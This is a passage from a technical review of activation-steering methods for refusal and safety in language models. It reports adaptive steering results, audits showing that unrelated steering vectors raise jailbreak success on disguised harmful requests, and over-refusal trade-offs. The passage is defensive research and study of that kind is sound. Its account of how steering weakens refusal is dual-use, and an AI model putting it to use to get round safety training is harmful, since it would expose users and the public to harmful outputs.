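| Everyday instructions | −51 | 0.09 | 6 | 0.22 |

Everyday instructions lie further from refusal than GCG attacks do, and both get about the same push towards it. Only p₂ separates them, by pushing the everyday instructions back towards compliance much more strongly. The values of α₁ flatten out at about 0.08 instead of following a straight line, so the software probably imposes a minimum, which would be one more setting.

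The method measures two directions but steers along only one, because Zhao and colleagues define c as the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction. This puts r and c on the same line, so their multipliers combine into a single net push. This explains why replacing c with a reversed copy of r made little difference. Llama still resisted 92% of attacks, and its compliance with harmless prompts fell from 98% to 95%.

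Across seven kinds of attack, AdaSteer raised the average defence success rate from about 45% to 92% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 41% to 92% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 30% to 86% in Gemma 2 9B. Compliance with harmless prompts rose in Llama and Gemma but fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen. Against the same attacks, Jailbreak Antidote, which steers a subset of the activation's dimensions at a fixed strength, reached 77% in Llama, 70% in Qwen and 42% in Gemma. The two methods also use different vectors, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap.

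Removing c shows more clearly what the harmfulness estimate contributes. Resistance to attacks stayed the same or rose slightly, but compliance with harmless prompts fell to 74% in Llama and 80% in Qwen. Everyday replies also got worse. In Gemma, a judge preferred the steered reply to the original 33% of the time without c and 48% with it (50% would mean no difference).

The fitted lines may not carry over to new kinds of input. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) applied AdaSteer to five models that accept images as well as text. When the models were asked to caption unsafe images, AdaSteer raised refusal by at most about 4 percentage points. On a set of image-based jailbreaks, it raised refusal from 65% to 92% in Qwen3.5 but lowered it from 18% to 11% in Gemma 3.

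### A risk score from the first three words

A harmful request to a multimodal model may look innocent in its text. The user asks for the steps of the activity named in the picture, and the picture contains the words "illegal underground drug manufacturing". Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, found that models pay too little attention to the part of the image that matters. Their method, MoRAS, estimates the risk before the model answers:

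1. The model describes the image in one sentence. The software adds this description and a safety instruction to the user's request.
2. The model starts a reply to the expanded request, but only for three tokens. The software compares its word probabilities at these positions with those of typical refusals, which it derives from 50 plainly harmful text requests. The result is a similarity S, in which later tokens count for less.
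3. A sigmoid function turns S into a risk score r between 0 and 1.
4. The model answers the original request, and the software steers the first three tokens of the reply at the last layer.

The formulas for the last two steps are

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

h ← h + r(p − h)

where p is the average activation for a refusal at that position. As in the access-control method of Zhang and colleagues, the strength is a fraction of the distance to a target. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, S₀ is 0.712 and k is about 16. A similarity of 0.5 gives r ≈ 0.03, and a similarity of 0.9 gives r ≈ 0.95.

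Park and colleagues then replaced r with a constant and kept everything else the same, which is an unusually direct test of adaptation. The attack column shows their average result across five sets of attacks, and the other two columns show ordinary ability with images.

| Strength | Successful attacks | MM-Vet score | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48% | 30.5 | 69.5% |
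| 0.25 | 39% | 30.1 | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 23.9 | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 6.2 | 3.0% |
| Adaptive | 7% | 30.5 | 69.5% |

No constant multiplier in the table performs nearly as well as the adaptive rule. At a multiplier of 0.25 the model is still unsafe, and at 0.75 it refuses too often to be useful. In one example, LLaVA steered at full strength refused to say whether a cat or a dog in a picture was larger.

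Much of the protection comes from the expanded request, though. When Park and colleagues let the model answer the expanded request without steering, attacks succeeded 7.1%, 2.8% and 3.5% of the time on three of the five sets. With the complete method, the rates were 7.6%, 2.8% and 2.6%. Adaptive steering mostly preserved this protection and recovered the two MM-Vet points that the safety instruction had taken away.

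It is also unclear how much the intermediate values of r matter. For LLaVA, r is between 0.1 and 0.9 only when the similarity is between about 0.57 and 0.85. Outside that range, the rule behaves much like an on/off switch. Comparing it with an actual on/off switch at S₀ would show whether intermediate strengths help.

The method calculates S₀ and k from 100 examples in little more than a minute, so the developer doesn't have to tune S₀ by hand for each model. Its value ranges from 0.52 to 0.84 across the five models. But the developer still has to choose how quickly the later tokens lose weight. Giving them more weight reduced successful attacks but also lowered ordinary ability, which is the same trade-off that α controls. Park and colleagues chose this weighting from a sweep on the benchmarks they report, so the LLaVA results may slightly overstate the method's performance. Over-refusal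 rose from 4% to 7% on XSTest and from 23% to 28% on a harder set.

### A push as long as the distance to the nearest class

D'Incà and colleagues avoid choosing a multiplier by deriving it from the geometry of the activations. Their method, MARS, takes its refusal direction u from text alone and applies it to images and videos. Image activations tend to lean towards refusal whatever the image shows, so the software first subtracts n, the average activation for randomly coloured images. It then calculates

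h꜀ = h − n

s = max(0, h꜀ · u) × u

α = (distance from h꜀ to the nearest class centre) / (length of s)

h ← h + αs

The class centres are the average activations for text requests the model accepts and for those it refuses. The maximum sets the steering strength to zero for any activation on the accepting side.

The division has an effect that is easy to overlook. The length of s measures how strongly the activation points towards refusal, and dividing by it cancels that information. The added vector is always as long as the distance to the nearest centre. In a two-dimensional example, let refusal be the horizontal direction, with the accepting centre at (−2, 0) and the refusing centre at (6, 0):

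| Centred activation | Distance to nearest centre | α | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 4) | 4.4 | no push | (−0.1, 4) |
| (0.1, 4) | 4.5 | 45 | (4.6, 4) |
| (1, 4) | 5.0 | 5 | (6, 4) |
| (1, 12) | 12.4 | 12.4 | (13.4, 12) |

The rule changes abruptly at zero, where two almost identical activations on either side get no push and a push of 4.5. The last row is more troubling, because the activation that least resembles either class gets the longest step. D'Incà and colleagues call the distance to the nearest centre a trust region, meaning that a step of this length should stay among activations like those in the examples, but the step goes in the refusal direction, not towards that centre. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, much of the distance probably comes from differences unrelated to refusal.

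The results are still good for most models. The table shows how often each model refused to caption unsafe and safe images, and its accuracy on MMMU, an exam with images.

| Model | Unsafe refused, unsteered | Unsafe refused, steered | Safe refused, steered | MMMU, unsteered | MMMU, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 43% | 1% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0% | 68% | 7% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
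| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11% | 70% | 10% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14% | 79% | 2% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23% | 51% | 1% | 50.8% | 38.2% |

Qwen3.5 refused almost none of the safe images in the over-refusal test, but its MMMU score fell by more than 12 points. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this drop to "modest over-refusal". As with CAST on mathematics, the over-refusal test did not predict the drop.

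These results don't show that the distance-based formula for α is better than a constant, because every ablation keeps it. The ablations remove only the centring, the layer selection and the switch. Centring and layer selection clearly matter. Without centring, Molmo2 declined to caption 99% of safe images, and steering every layer of InternVL instead of a selected one reduced accuracy on a harder version of MMMU from 36.5% to 18.0%. The developer doesn't have to tune a multiplier, but does need labelled text examples, which the software uses to score each layer on three criteria and pick the best.

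Choosing a better strength doesn't necessarily produce a better refusal. When a user asked how to put a bird in the distressed state shown in a video, Molmo2 with MARS declined to help harm an animal and suggested calling a rescue organisation or a vet. For several other requests, it replied only "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request". The formula sets how far to move towards the model's average refusal, so a model that typically refuses curtly will probably continue to do so.

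### A learned gate for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each steered layer to recognise tokens that need steering. The classifier's output is a gate g between 0 and 1, which scales whatever steering method the developer already uses. For an ordinary steering vector, the method (DSAS) reduces to

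g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ · h + b)))

h ← h + λgv

where training determines θ and b, and λ is a global multiplier. With λ = 2, a token with g = 0.9 gets a multiplier of 1.8 and one with g = 0.05 gets 0.1. Each layer reads activations that earlier layers have already steered, so a token that has moved far enough gets a weaker push from then on.

The main experiments aimed to reduce toxic language. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gates on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, using the average activation of each sentence because individual tokens had no labels. They first compressed the activations to five dimensions to avoid fitting noise with so few examples.

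Their comparison with fixed steering is fairer than most because they varied the global multiplier for both methods. The table gives the lowest toxicity each method reached while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
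| CAA with gates | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with gates | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

The gates helped in every pairing, and CAA with gates beat CAST and AlphaSteer in all three models. Perplexity and MMLU stayed within the same limits throughout, so the improvement doesn't come from allowing more damage to general performance. The steering acted on attention outputs and the models were small, so the gain may differ in size for refusal vectors in the residual stream of a larger model.

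In a case study with an innocuous topic, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals such as "That content is against usage policy". Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model with ordinary CAA at λ = 1 began to write about creating an instance of a "User" class. With gates and λ = 2, it continued the fairy tale. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the model with gated CAA wrote that the monkey "lives in the file" and then discussed positive numbers. Gated versions of ITI and a third steering method gave more sensible continuations about cheese and apples, but none of the three methods produced a refusal. Gates protect text that doesn't need steering, but when they open, the output still depends on the vector and on λ.

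DSAS still requires tuning λ, and it also requires choosing a set of neutral examples, the number of dimensions to retain and a minimum classifier accuracy below which a layer is not steered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues set this minimum to zero for toxicity and 75% for bananas. If a classifier learns nothing useful, its output is about 0.5 for every token, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary steering at about half strength. This failure is fairly mild, but with a refusal rule it would bring back over-refusal.

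### Correcting tokens as the model writes

The need for steering can change during a reply, or over a long conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests two rules that leave a token alone once it lies on the right side of a boundary. Unlike random sparse steering, which picks tokens by lot, they pick them by position. Let u be the steering direction with length 1, ρ = h · u the token's position along it, and m a boundary that a classifier learns from examples of good and bad behaviour. Both rules act only if ρ < m:

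target rule: h ← h + (t − ρ)u, where t = (average position of good examples) + α × (their standard deviation)

mirror rule: h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)u

The target rule moves every token it catches to the same place, much like ACE behind a detector. At α = 1, the mirror rule reflects the token across the boundary, so a token that is only slightly wrong gets only a slight push. Suppose dishonest examples average −4 and honest ones 4, with a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary at 0. A fixed vector as long as the gap between the averages adds 8 to everything. At α = 1, the three methods give these positions:

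| Token starts at | Fixed vector | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

A fixed vector pushes a token's activation furthest past those of the examples when the token was already honest. Most tokens in a long reply may already be honest, and steering damages each of them unnecessarily.

The researchers tested the methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, or to be dismissive to someone in distress. The goal of steering was to restore honesty or compassion despite the prompt. For each method, they chose the layer, α and token positions that gave the highest trait score while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence.

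In single replies from Llama, the choice of method made little difference to the behaviour itself. Honesty reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion about 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. The methods differed more in their effect on MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions. The fixed vector already lowered these scores at its chosen setting, while the mirror rule preserved them best. The target rule also preserved them, except when it steered Llama towards honesty. Ordinary benchmark text then fell near or below the boundary, so the rule classified it as dishonest and moved it all the way to the target. The mirror rule also misclassified this text but did less damage, because it moves text near the boundary only slightly.

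To test longer conversations, the researchers had an unsteered copy of the model play the user, for five turns in the honesty scenarios and ten in the compassion ones. All three methods maintained the desired trait, but with the fixed vector, coherence declined over the ten turns of emotional support, and Llama repeated more whole sentences and four-word phrases than with either rule. Repetition was lowest with the mirror rule, and in the honesty conversations it stayed close to that of an unsteered model with an honest prompt. This comparison matters because some repetition is normal as a conversation grows.

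The same honesty vector worked in settings unlike its training examples. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, it raised Llama's honesty from 54% to 81% with the target rule and to 76% with the mirror rule. The original vector also worked on a version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, raising honesty from 46% to 79% with the target rule and to 75% with the mirror rule. These tests don't include the fixed vector, so they are stronger evidence for the direction than for the adaptive rules.

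The layer, α and the choice between steering all tokens or only the reply still need tuning, but both rules worked over a wider range of layers and α values than the fixed vector, whose results could be spoiled by a small change in either. The researchers leave refusal to future work. It would be a good test because a constant vector keeps steering towards refusal throughout the reply, whereas a rule that stops steering once the model has declined might let the rest of the reply explain the decision or offer safe help.

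### One number or several

Methods that adapt the strength still need tuning. They replace α with a rule that has several settings, some of which a program can estimate from examples. Park and colleagues' two calibrated numbers and the boundary in the honesty experiments reduce the tuning work, since nobody has to search for them. AdaSteer's four coefficients reduce it less, because the researchers still adjusted them by grid search. DSAS and the mirror rule keep a global multiplier that works much like α.

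Tuning more coefficients also enlarges the search. Trying nine values for one fixed multiplier gives nine candidates, while trying nine values for each of four coefficients gives 6,561, with a much greater risk of picking one that does well on a small validation set by chance.

Adjusting the strength to the input or token gives developers a better trade-off than a constant strength. The strongest evidence is Park and colleagues' test against three constant strengths and the DSAS comparison at equal damage. In the honesty experiments, the result was also less sensitive to small errors in the settings. These benefits seem worth a few extra parameters for a refusal rule.

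However, failures are harder to find with these methods. A fixed multiplier that is too large does some damage to almost every reply, so even a modest test will reveal it. An adaptive rule causes damage when it misclassifies the input, as with Qwen3.5 on exam questions and Llama on ordinary text that looked dishonest, so testing it requires a wide variety of harmless prompts. Recording the strengths that the rule assigns during the test also helps. If everyday coding questions regularly get a strong push towards refusal, the developer can see this in the log before users complain.

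## Audits of effects on other safety behaviour

A steering vector for one behaviour can weaken a seemingly unrelated safety rule. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested CAA vectors for nine behaviours other than refusal, including sycophancy, corrigibility and hallucination, in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

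One audit tested steering multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 on 100 harmful requests, asked both as plain questions and in two disguises that wrap fixed wording around the request. The judge model set unintelligible replies aside instead of counting them as safe. Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points on plain requests, but some vectors raised it by more than 30 points on disguised ones.

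The name of a behaviour is a poor guide to how steering towards it affects the success of attacks. Sycophancy vectors generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect if the model becomes more agreeable. But a vector towards coordinating with other AI systems, which sounds like a safety risk, made attacks less successful. A vector towards opposing LGBTQ rights also made attacks less successful, and it made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

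### How a vector pushes against refusal

Li and colleagues explain these effects by the overlap between each vector and the refusal direction. Let r be the refusal direction, rescaled to length 1. Adding αv changes an activation's position along r by

α(v · r) = α × (length of v) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and r. If the cosine is negative, a positive multiplier moves every request away from refusal.

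Suppose a vector v for an unrelated behaviour has length 10 and a cosine of −0.3 with r, so v · r = −3. Suppose also that the model refuses any request whose position along r is above 4.

| Request | Unsteered | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Disguised harmful | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Harmless but alarmingly worded | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 5 |
| Everyday | −3 | −4.5 | −6 | 0 |

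Steering at α = 0.5 has no visible effect. At α = 1, the model still refuses the openly harmful request but answers the disguised one. Reversing the sign of α makes the model refuse the disguised request, but also a harmless one.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues measured how fast attack success changed with α for each vector, then fitted a straight line to these slopes against the cosines. With one of the disguises, the cosine explained 85 to 91% of the variation in slope in five of the six models. It explained only 2% in Qwen2.5 3B, but steering had changed that model's attack success by only 1.4 points on average under that disguise, so there was little variation to explain. With the other disguise, the cosine explained 88% for the same model. Each line was fitted to only nine vectors, but the pattern recurs across models and kinds of request.

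The lines were steeper in larger Qwen models, although on plain requests they did not get steadily steeper with size. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this interference. That may be right, but the cosine leaves out the length of the vector, and they did not convert α to relative strength, so the same α could mean stronger steering in the larger models.

If the overlap with r does the damage, removing it should help. The obvious repair is

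v′ = v − (v · r)r

which would leave every row of the example unchanged at any α. In the real models it reduced the average disturbance by only 11 to 25%. In Qwen2.5 14B, for instance, the average change in attack success under one disguise went from 20.6 points to 17.4.

Li and colleagues offer two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) suggest, and later layers may recreate the part that the repair removed. Either way, a high correlation with the cosine does not show that r causes most of the effect, because vectors that point against r probably point against other refusal-related directions too. The cosine is therefore much more useful for identifying risky vectors before use than for repairing them.

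### Vectors that a developer might really use

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built vectors for two ordinary product goals: refusing fewer harmless requests and replying in JSON, a structured data format. They then sent three models 400 plainly worded harmful requests.

In Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%. The rise in harmful answers is unsurprising, since the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, but it far outweighs the benefit of fewer refusals.

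The JSON result is more informative because output format is unrelated to harm. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74% and the share of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%. When an automated attack rewrote the requests, the vector raised the attack's success rate from 77% to 89%.

Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that opens with a curly bracket cannot also open with a refusal such as "I'm sorry", and a model that has begun an answer tends to continue it. They advise developers to repeat safety tests whenever the vector, layer or steering strength changes.

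Steering can also change safety behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three models to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or remove refusal, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Vectors against hallucinations that contradict a supplied text shifted Gemma 2 2B towards left-leaning political statements and Llama 3.1 8B towards right-leaning ones. They also made Llama partly willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral questions, even when steering was applied only if a condition was met.

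Conditional steering reduced side effects overall, as did a limit on the choice of multiplier. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any combination of layer and multiplier that changed the model's predictions on everyday instructions by more than a set amount. Without that limit, steering for refusal removal and hallucination had a stronger intended effect, but the side effects often more than doubled.

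### Why ordinary safety tests miss the damage

Goyal and Daumé (2026) show in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that a model steered to reduce over-refusal can pass the obvious check, that it still refuses harmful requests, while its protection against disguised requests collapses. They tested five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. For methods with a multiplier, they tried values from 0.5 to 4 and kept the one with the largest gap between how often the model answered harmless but alarming requests and how often it answered plainly harmful ones.

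The table gives the results for difference-of-means vectors before and after steering. The last two columns show the share of replies that a safety classifier rated harmless.

| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safe replies, plain harmful requests | Safe replies, disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
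| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety on disguised requests fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 28 points, compared with 4 points on plain requests. Fluency and benchmark scores mostly held up, so checking them would not have revealed the loss either.

For the vectors in the table, Goyal and Daumé added refusals of harmful requests to the positive examples to preserve this behaviour, but the results were similar without these examples. Another method used a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction and still lost 9 to 25 points on disguised requests. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that removing the overlap with one refusal direction leaves most of the interference.

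Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. Disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, at least along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Steering the model to answer harmless requests more often therefore also makes it answer disguised harmful ones more often.

The search for α can make this worse. Suppose the earlier example also includes a harmless request at 6.5, which the model wrongly refuses. With α = 0.5, the request moves to 5 and the model still refuses it. With α = 1, it moves to 3.5 and the model answers it, while the openly harmful request, now at 6, stays safely above the threshold. A search that tests only these two requests will choose α = 1, even though this also moves the disguised request down to 3, below the threshold.

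Adding disguised requests to the validation set is the natural remedy. Goyal and Daumé warn that a multiplier tuned on known attacks may not work against new ones, which is a good reason to reserve some kinds of attack for the final test.

### Constrained ablation

Li and Kasneci, who both worked on the nine-vector audit, have since proposed a better repair in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026). Their method learns which direction to remove from a steering vector instead of assuming that it is the known refusal direction. They call the method CAST, but that acronym also stands for conditional activation steering, so "constrained ablation" is a clearer name.

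The method leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the vector v:

1. Start with a random direction b of length 1. Remove it from the vector, giving v − (v · b)b, and rescale the result to the length of v, so that a given α still adds a vector of the same length.
2. Run the steered model on about 1,800 harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. Compare the probabilities of typical refusal words in the first four tokens with those of the unsteered model. The safety loss rises if steering has made these words less likely.
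3. Run it on 800 to 900 prompts about the intended behaviour. The predictions must stay close to those under the original vector.
4. Run it on 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. Refusal words must not become more likely than in the unsteered model.
5. Adjust b by gradient descent to lower the safety loss, and repeat with new batches.

The limits in steps 3 and 4 enter through two weights, λₑ and λ_f. The quantity to minimise is

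L_safety + λₑ(L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f(L_false − ε_f)

where εₑ is the permitted change in the intended effect and ε_f, the permitted increase in false refusal, is zero. Whenever a loss exceeds its limit, the software raises the corresponding weight, and whenever the loss is within the limit, it lowers the weight. This saves the developer from balancing the three losses by hand. The whole procedure takes about 90 minutes on one GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model.

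Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, the three behaviours that steering changed most reliably. Here self-awareness means confidence in being a capable text model. The table gives the attack success rate at α = 1, averaged over the three vectors and seven conditions. The conditions are plain requests and six kinds of attack, three of which were not used in the training.

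| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Known refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The worst single combination also improved. In Llama, it fell from 51.2% with the original vector to 8.3%, whereas removing the known refusal direction left it at 51.4%.

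Both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering, even though the method only removes something, because the optimiser can choose b freely. In the earlier example, v is (−3, 9.5), where the first component is the refusal direction and the second is everything else. Removing the refusal direction itself gives (0, 9.5). Removing a slightly tilted direction, proportional to (−4, 0.4), gives roughly (0.9, 9.1), and rescaling this to length 10 gives about (1, 9.95). The repaired vector now pushes towards refusal, and its other component is a little larger than before.

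The safety loss keeps falling as refusal words become more likely, so the optimiser is likely to find directions that promote them. Li and Kasneci describe the result as removing a separable component that harms safety. It may be more accurate to say that the method finds a nearby vector with a better set of effects. The difference hardly matters to a developer, but it means that the original vector did not necessarily contain the learned direction.

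The limits on side effects are necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for the corrigibility vector in Llama, attack success fell slightly below the unsteered rate, but false refusal rose by 50 percentage points. With both limits in place, no repaired vector at α = ±1 raised false refusal on XSTest by more than 3.2 points over the unsteered model. The repaired vectors kept almost all of their intended effect in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama, and about 75% of it in Qwen2.5 14B under positive steering.

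### The repair at other multipliers

Li and Kasneci trained the repair at α = ±0.5 for the two smaller models and ±0.25 for Qwen2.5 14B, whose activations are larger at the steered layer. They used small values because the model's response is roughly proportional to α in that range, which makes the interfering part easier to isolate. They tested the repaired vectors at ±0.5, ±1 and ±1.5.

These results for Llama 3.1 8B are percentage-point changes in attack success from the unsteered model, averaged over the seven conditions.

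| α | All three vectors, original | All three vectors, repaired | Corrigibility, original | Corrigibility, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.0 | +0.3 | +3.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 | +11.0 | +0.7 | +21.3 | +1.5 |
| 1.5 | +23.9 | +2.7 | +42.3 | +7.4 |

Doubling the multiplier α from 0.5 to 1 increased the damage from the original vectors more than fivefold, so a developer who tested at 0.5 and then doubled the strength would have badly underestimated the risk. The S-shaped curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived also steepens this way near its lower end, where the behaviour is still rare.

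A vector for corrigibility, a property that safety researchers want, did the most harm in this model. The repair removed most of that harm, but more remained at α = 1.5, three times the training value. Li and Kasneci state that the repaired vectors stay within 5 points of the unsteered model, which is true of averages over the three behaviours. Under one attack, however, the repaired corrigibility vector raised attack success by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 for the original. In Qwen2.5 14B, the repaired vectors left average attack success about a point below the unsteered rate, even at six times its training multiplier.

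The projection account does not fully explain the effects of negative multipliers. If overlap with one direction were the only factor, a vector that weakens refusal at α = 1.5 should strengthen it at α = −1.5. The Qwen models roughly follow this pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the original vectors raised attack success by 24 points at 1.5 and by 9 points at −1.5, which the sign of the cosine would not have predicted.

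The direction to remove has to be learned separately for each vector. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three behaviours and removed that average from a sycophancy vector, the rise in attack success shrank from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. The developer also has to set the limit εₑ, and a looser limit improves safety but weakens the intended effect.

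### Rules and models that nobody has audited

None of these audits adds a vector for an explicit safety rule, such as refusing weapons questions or withholding salary records, and then checks the model's other safety behaviour. Siu and colleagues left out refusal-inducing vectors because they expected them to make the models refuse everything, and because attack success was already below 5%, which left little to improve. Those are fair reasons for a benchmark of attack resistance, but they do not show whether a refusal vector at a moderate multiplier makes a model less honest, more sycophantic or less willing to accept correction.

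Combinations of rules are also untested. A vector for withholding records probably points somewhat towards refusal, so its most likely side effect is over-refusal. A rule that requires an answer, such as "always give nurses the dosage they ask for", is more worrying because every example that follows the rule complies with the request. By the same arithmetic as for the compliance vector, its vector could weaken every refusal rule the model has. Computing the cosine between the two vectors takes seconds and would flag the clearest conflicts, but only a test with disguised requests at the chosen α can rule out the rest.

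The largest model audited has 32 billion parameters, and Li and Kasneci tested their repair only on models with up to 14 billion. All the models were at least two years old by late 2026. None of these researchers tested the adaptive methods built for refusal, although Xiong and colleagues adjusted the strength of their JSON vector for each token.

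## Comparisons with prompting, training and external enforcement

If a developer can state a rule in a sentence, putting it in the prompt usually works better than steering. *DIAL* (2026) tested checkable instructions such as "respond in JSON" on Gemma 2 9B. The model followed the instruction in 73% of test cases when the prompt included it, 54% when a purpose-built steering method replaced it, and 77% with both. Steering beats prompting in a few comparisons, mostly on personality and tone, but the strongest case is for using it alongside other safeguards.

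### Traits and knowledge

Bas and Novak steered 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts asking for it and five asking for its opposite or for something neutral, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They added the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15. For comparison, they placed a one-sentence prompt, such as "You are a pirate", before the question. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

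| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering's two wins are small enough that a more careful prompt might reverse them, but its losses are too large to be explained by the wording of the prompt. Bas and Novak interpret the results to mean that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has, such as how anxious it sounds, but can't supply facts. For example, a "Marie Curie" vector may change the style of a reply without adding facts about her life. Results for the fifth category, style and format, varied widely. Steering handled double spacing well, but replies steered towards capital letters often scored below the prompted ones.

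This suggests that a steering vector is better suited to a safety rule like a general reluctance to help with weapons than to one specifying which staff may read which files. Two earlier results are consistent with this. In the multi-level evaluation by Xu and colleagues, difference-of-means steering hardly worked for exact words, and Macocco and colleagues found that steering removed toxic language better than it injected topics.

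Steering produced much worse text than prompting. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4.1. However, these averages cover all trials, including those with multipliers as high as 20, where hardly any of the text was coherent. A developer who chose α carefully would probably lose much less quality.

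Bas and Novak steered the model towards deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and hallucination, and found these among the easiest behaviours to amplify. Hallucination scores rose more than 60 points above the prompting baseline, although some of that increase may come from broken text that the judge scored as hallucination. They see this as a warning that anyone with access to a model's activations could undo its safety training with little effort. These results don't show that subtracting the same vectors would make a model honest. Raj's hallucination vector increased hallucination whether the multiplier was positive or negative.

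Bas and Novak also tried to predict which behaviours would steer well. Across the 50 behaviours, the gap between the positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with steering success, which is practically zero. Hundia and colleagues got useful predictions from d′, which also accounts for the spread within each group, but they used it to rank layers for one behaviour, not to compare behaviours. A large gap may therefore help a developer decide which layer to add a refusal vector to, without showing whether the vector will work.

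### Written rules on format, length and wording

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing written rules directly. It used four models with up to 9 billion parameters and instructions from IFEval, a benchmark whose rules a short program can check, such as wrapping the reply in quotation marks, using at most three sentences, or not mentioning a given word.

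Their steering direction u is a difference of means, rescaled to length 1, from pairs of prompts. One prompt contains only a request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the other adds the rule. For format rules, the strength is not a fixed α. The software computes

c = z̄ − h · u

and adds cu to the activation h, where z̄ is the average position along u of prompts that contain the rule. If that average is 12, a request at position 3 gets a push of 9. A request at 11, perhaps because the prompt already states the rule, gets a push of 1. This is the same idea as affine concept editing: every token ends up at the position typical of a prompt with the rule in it.

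Without the rule in the prompt, the models satisfied format rules about 10% of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence that happened to need no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. Putting the rule in the prompt without steering raised it to between 60 and 90%, depending on the model, so the vector conveys some of the instruction but much less than the written rule does. Adding the vector to the written rule notably improved compliance in two of the four models.

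Even these figures somewhat favor steering, because Stolfo and colleagues chose the layer for each rule using separate validation prompts. If no layer improved the validation results for a rule, they left the model unsteered for that rule.

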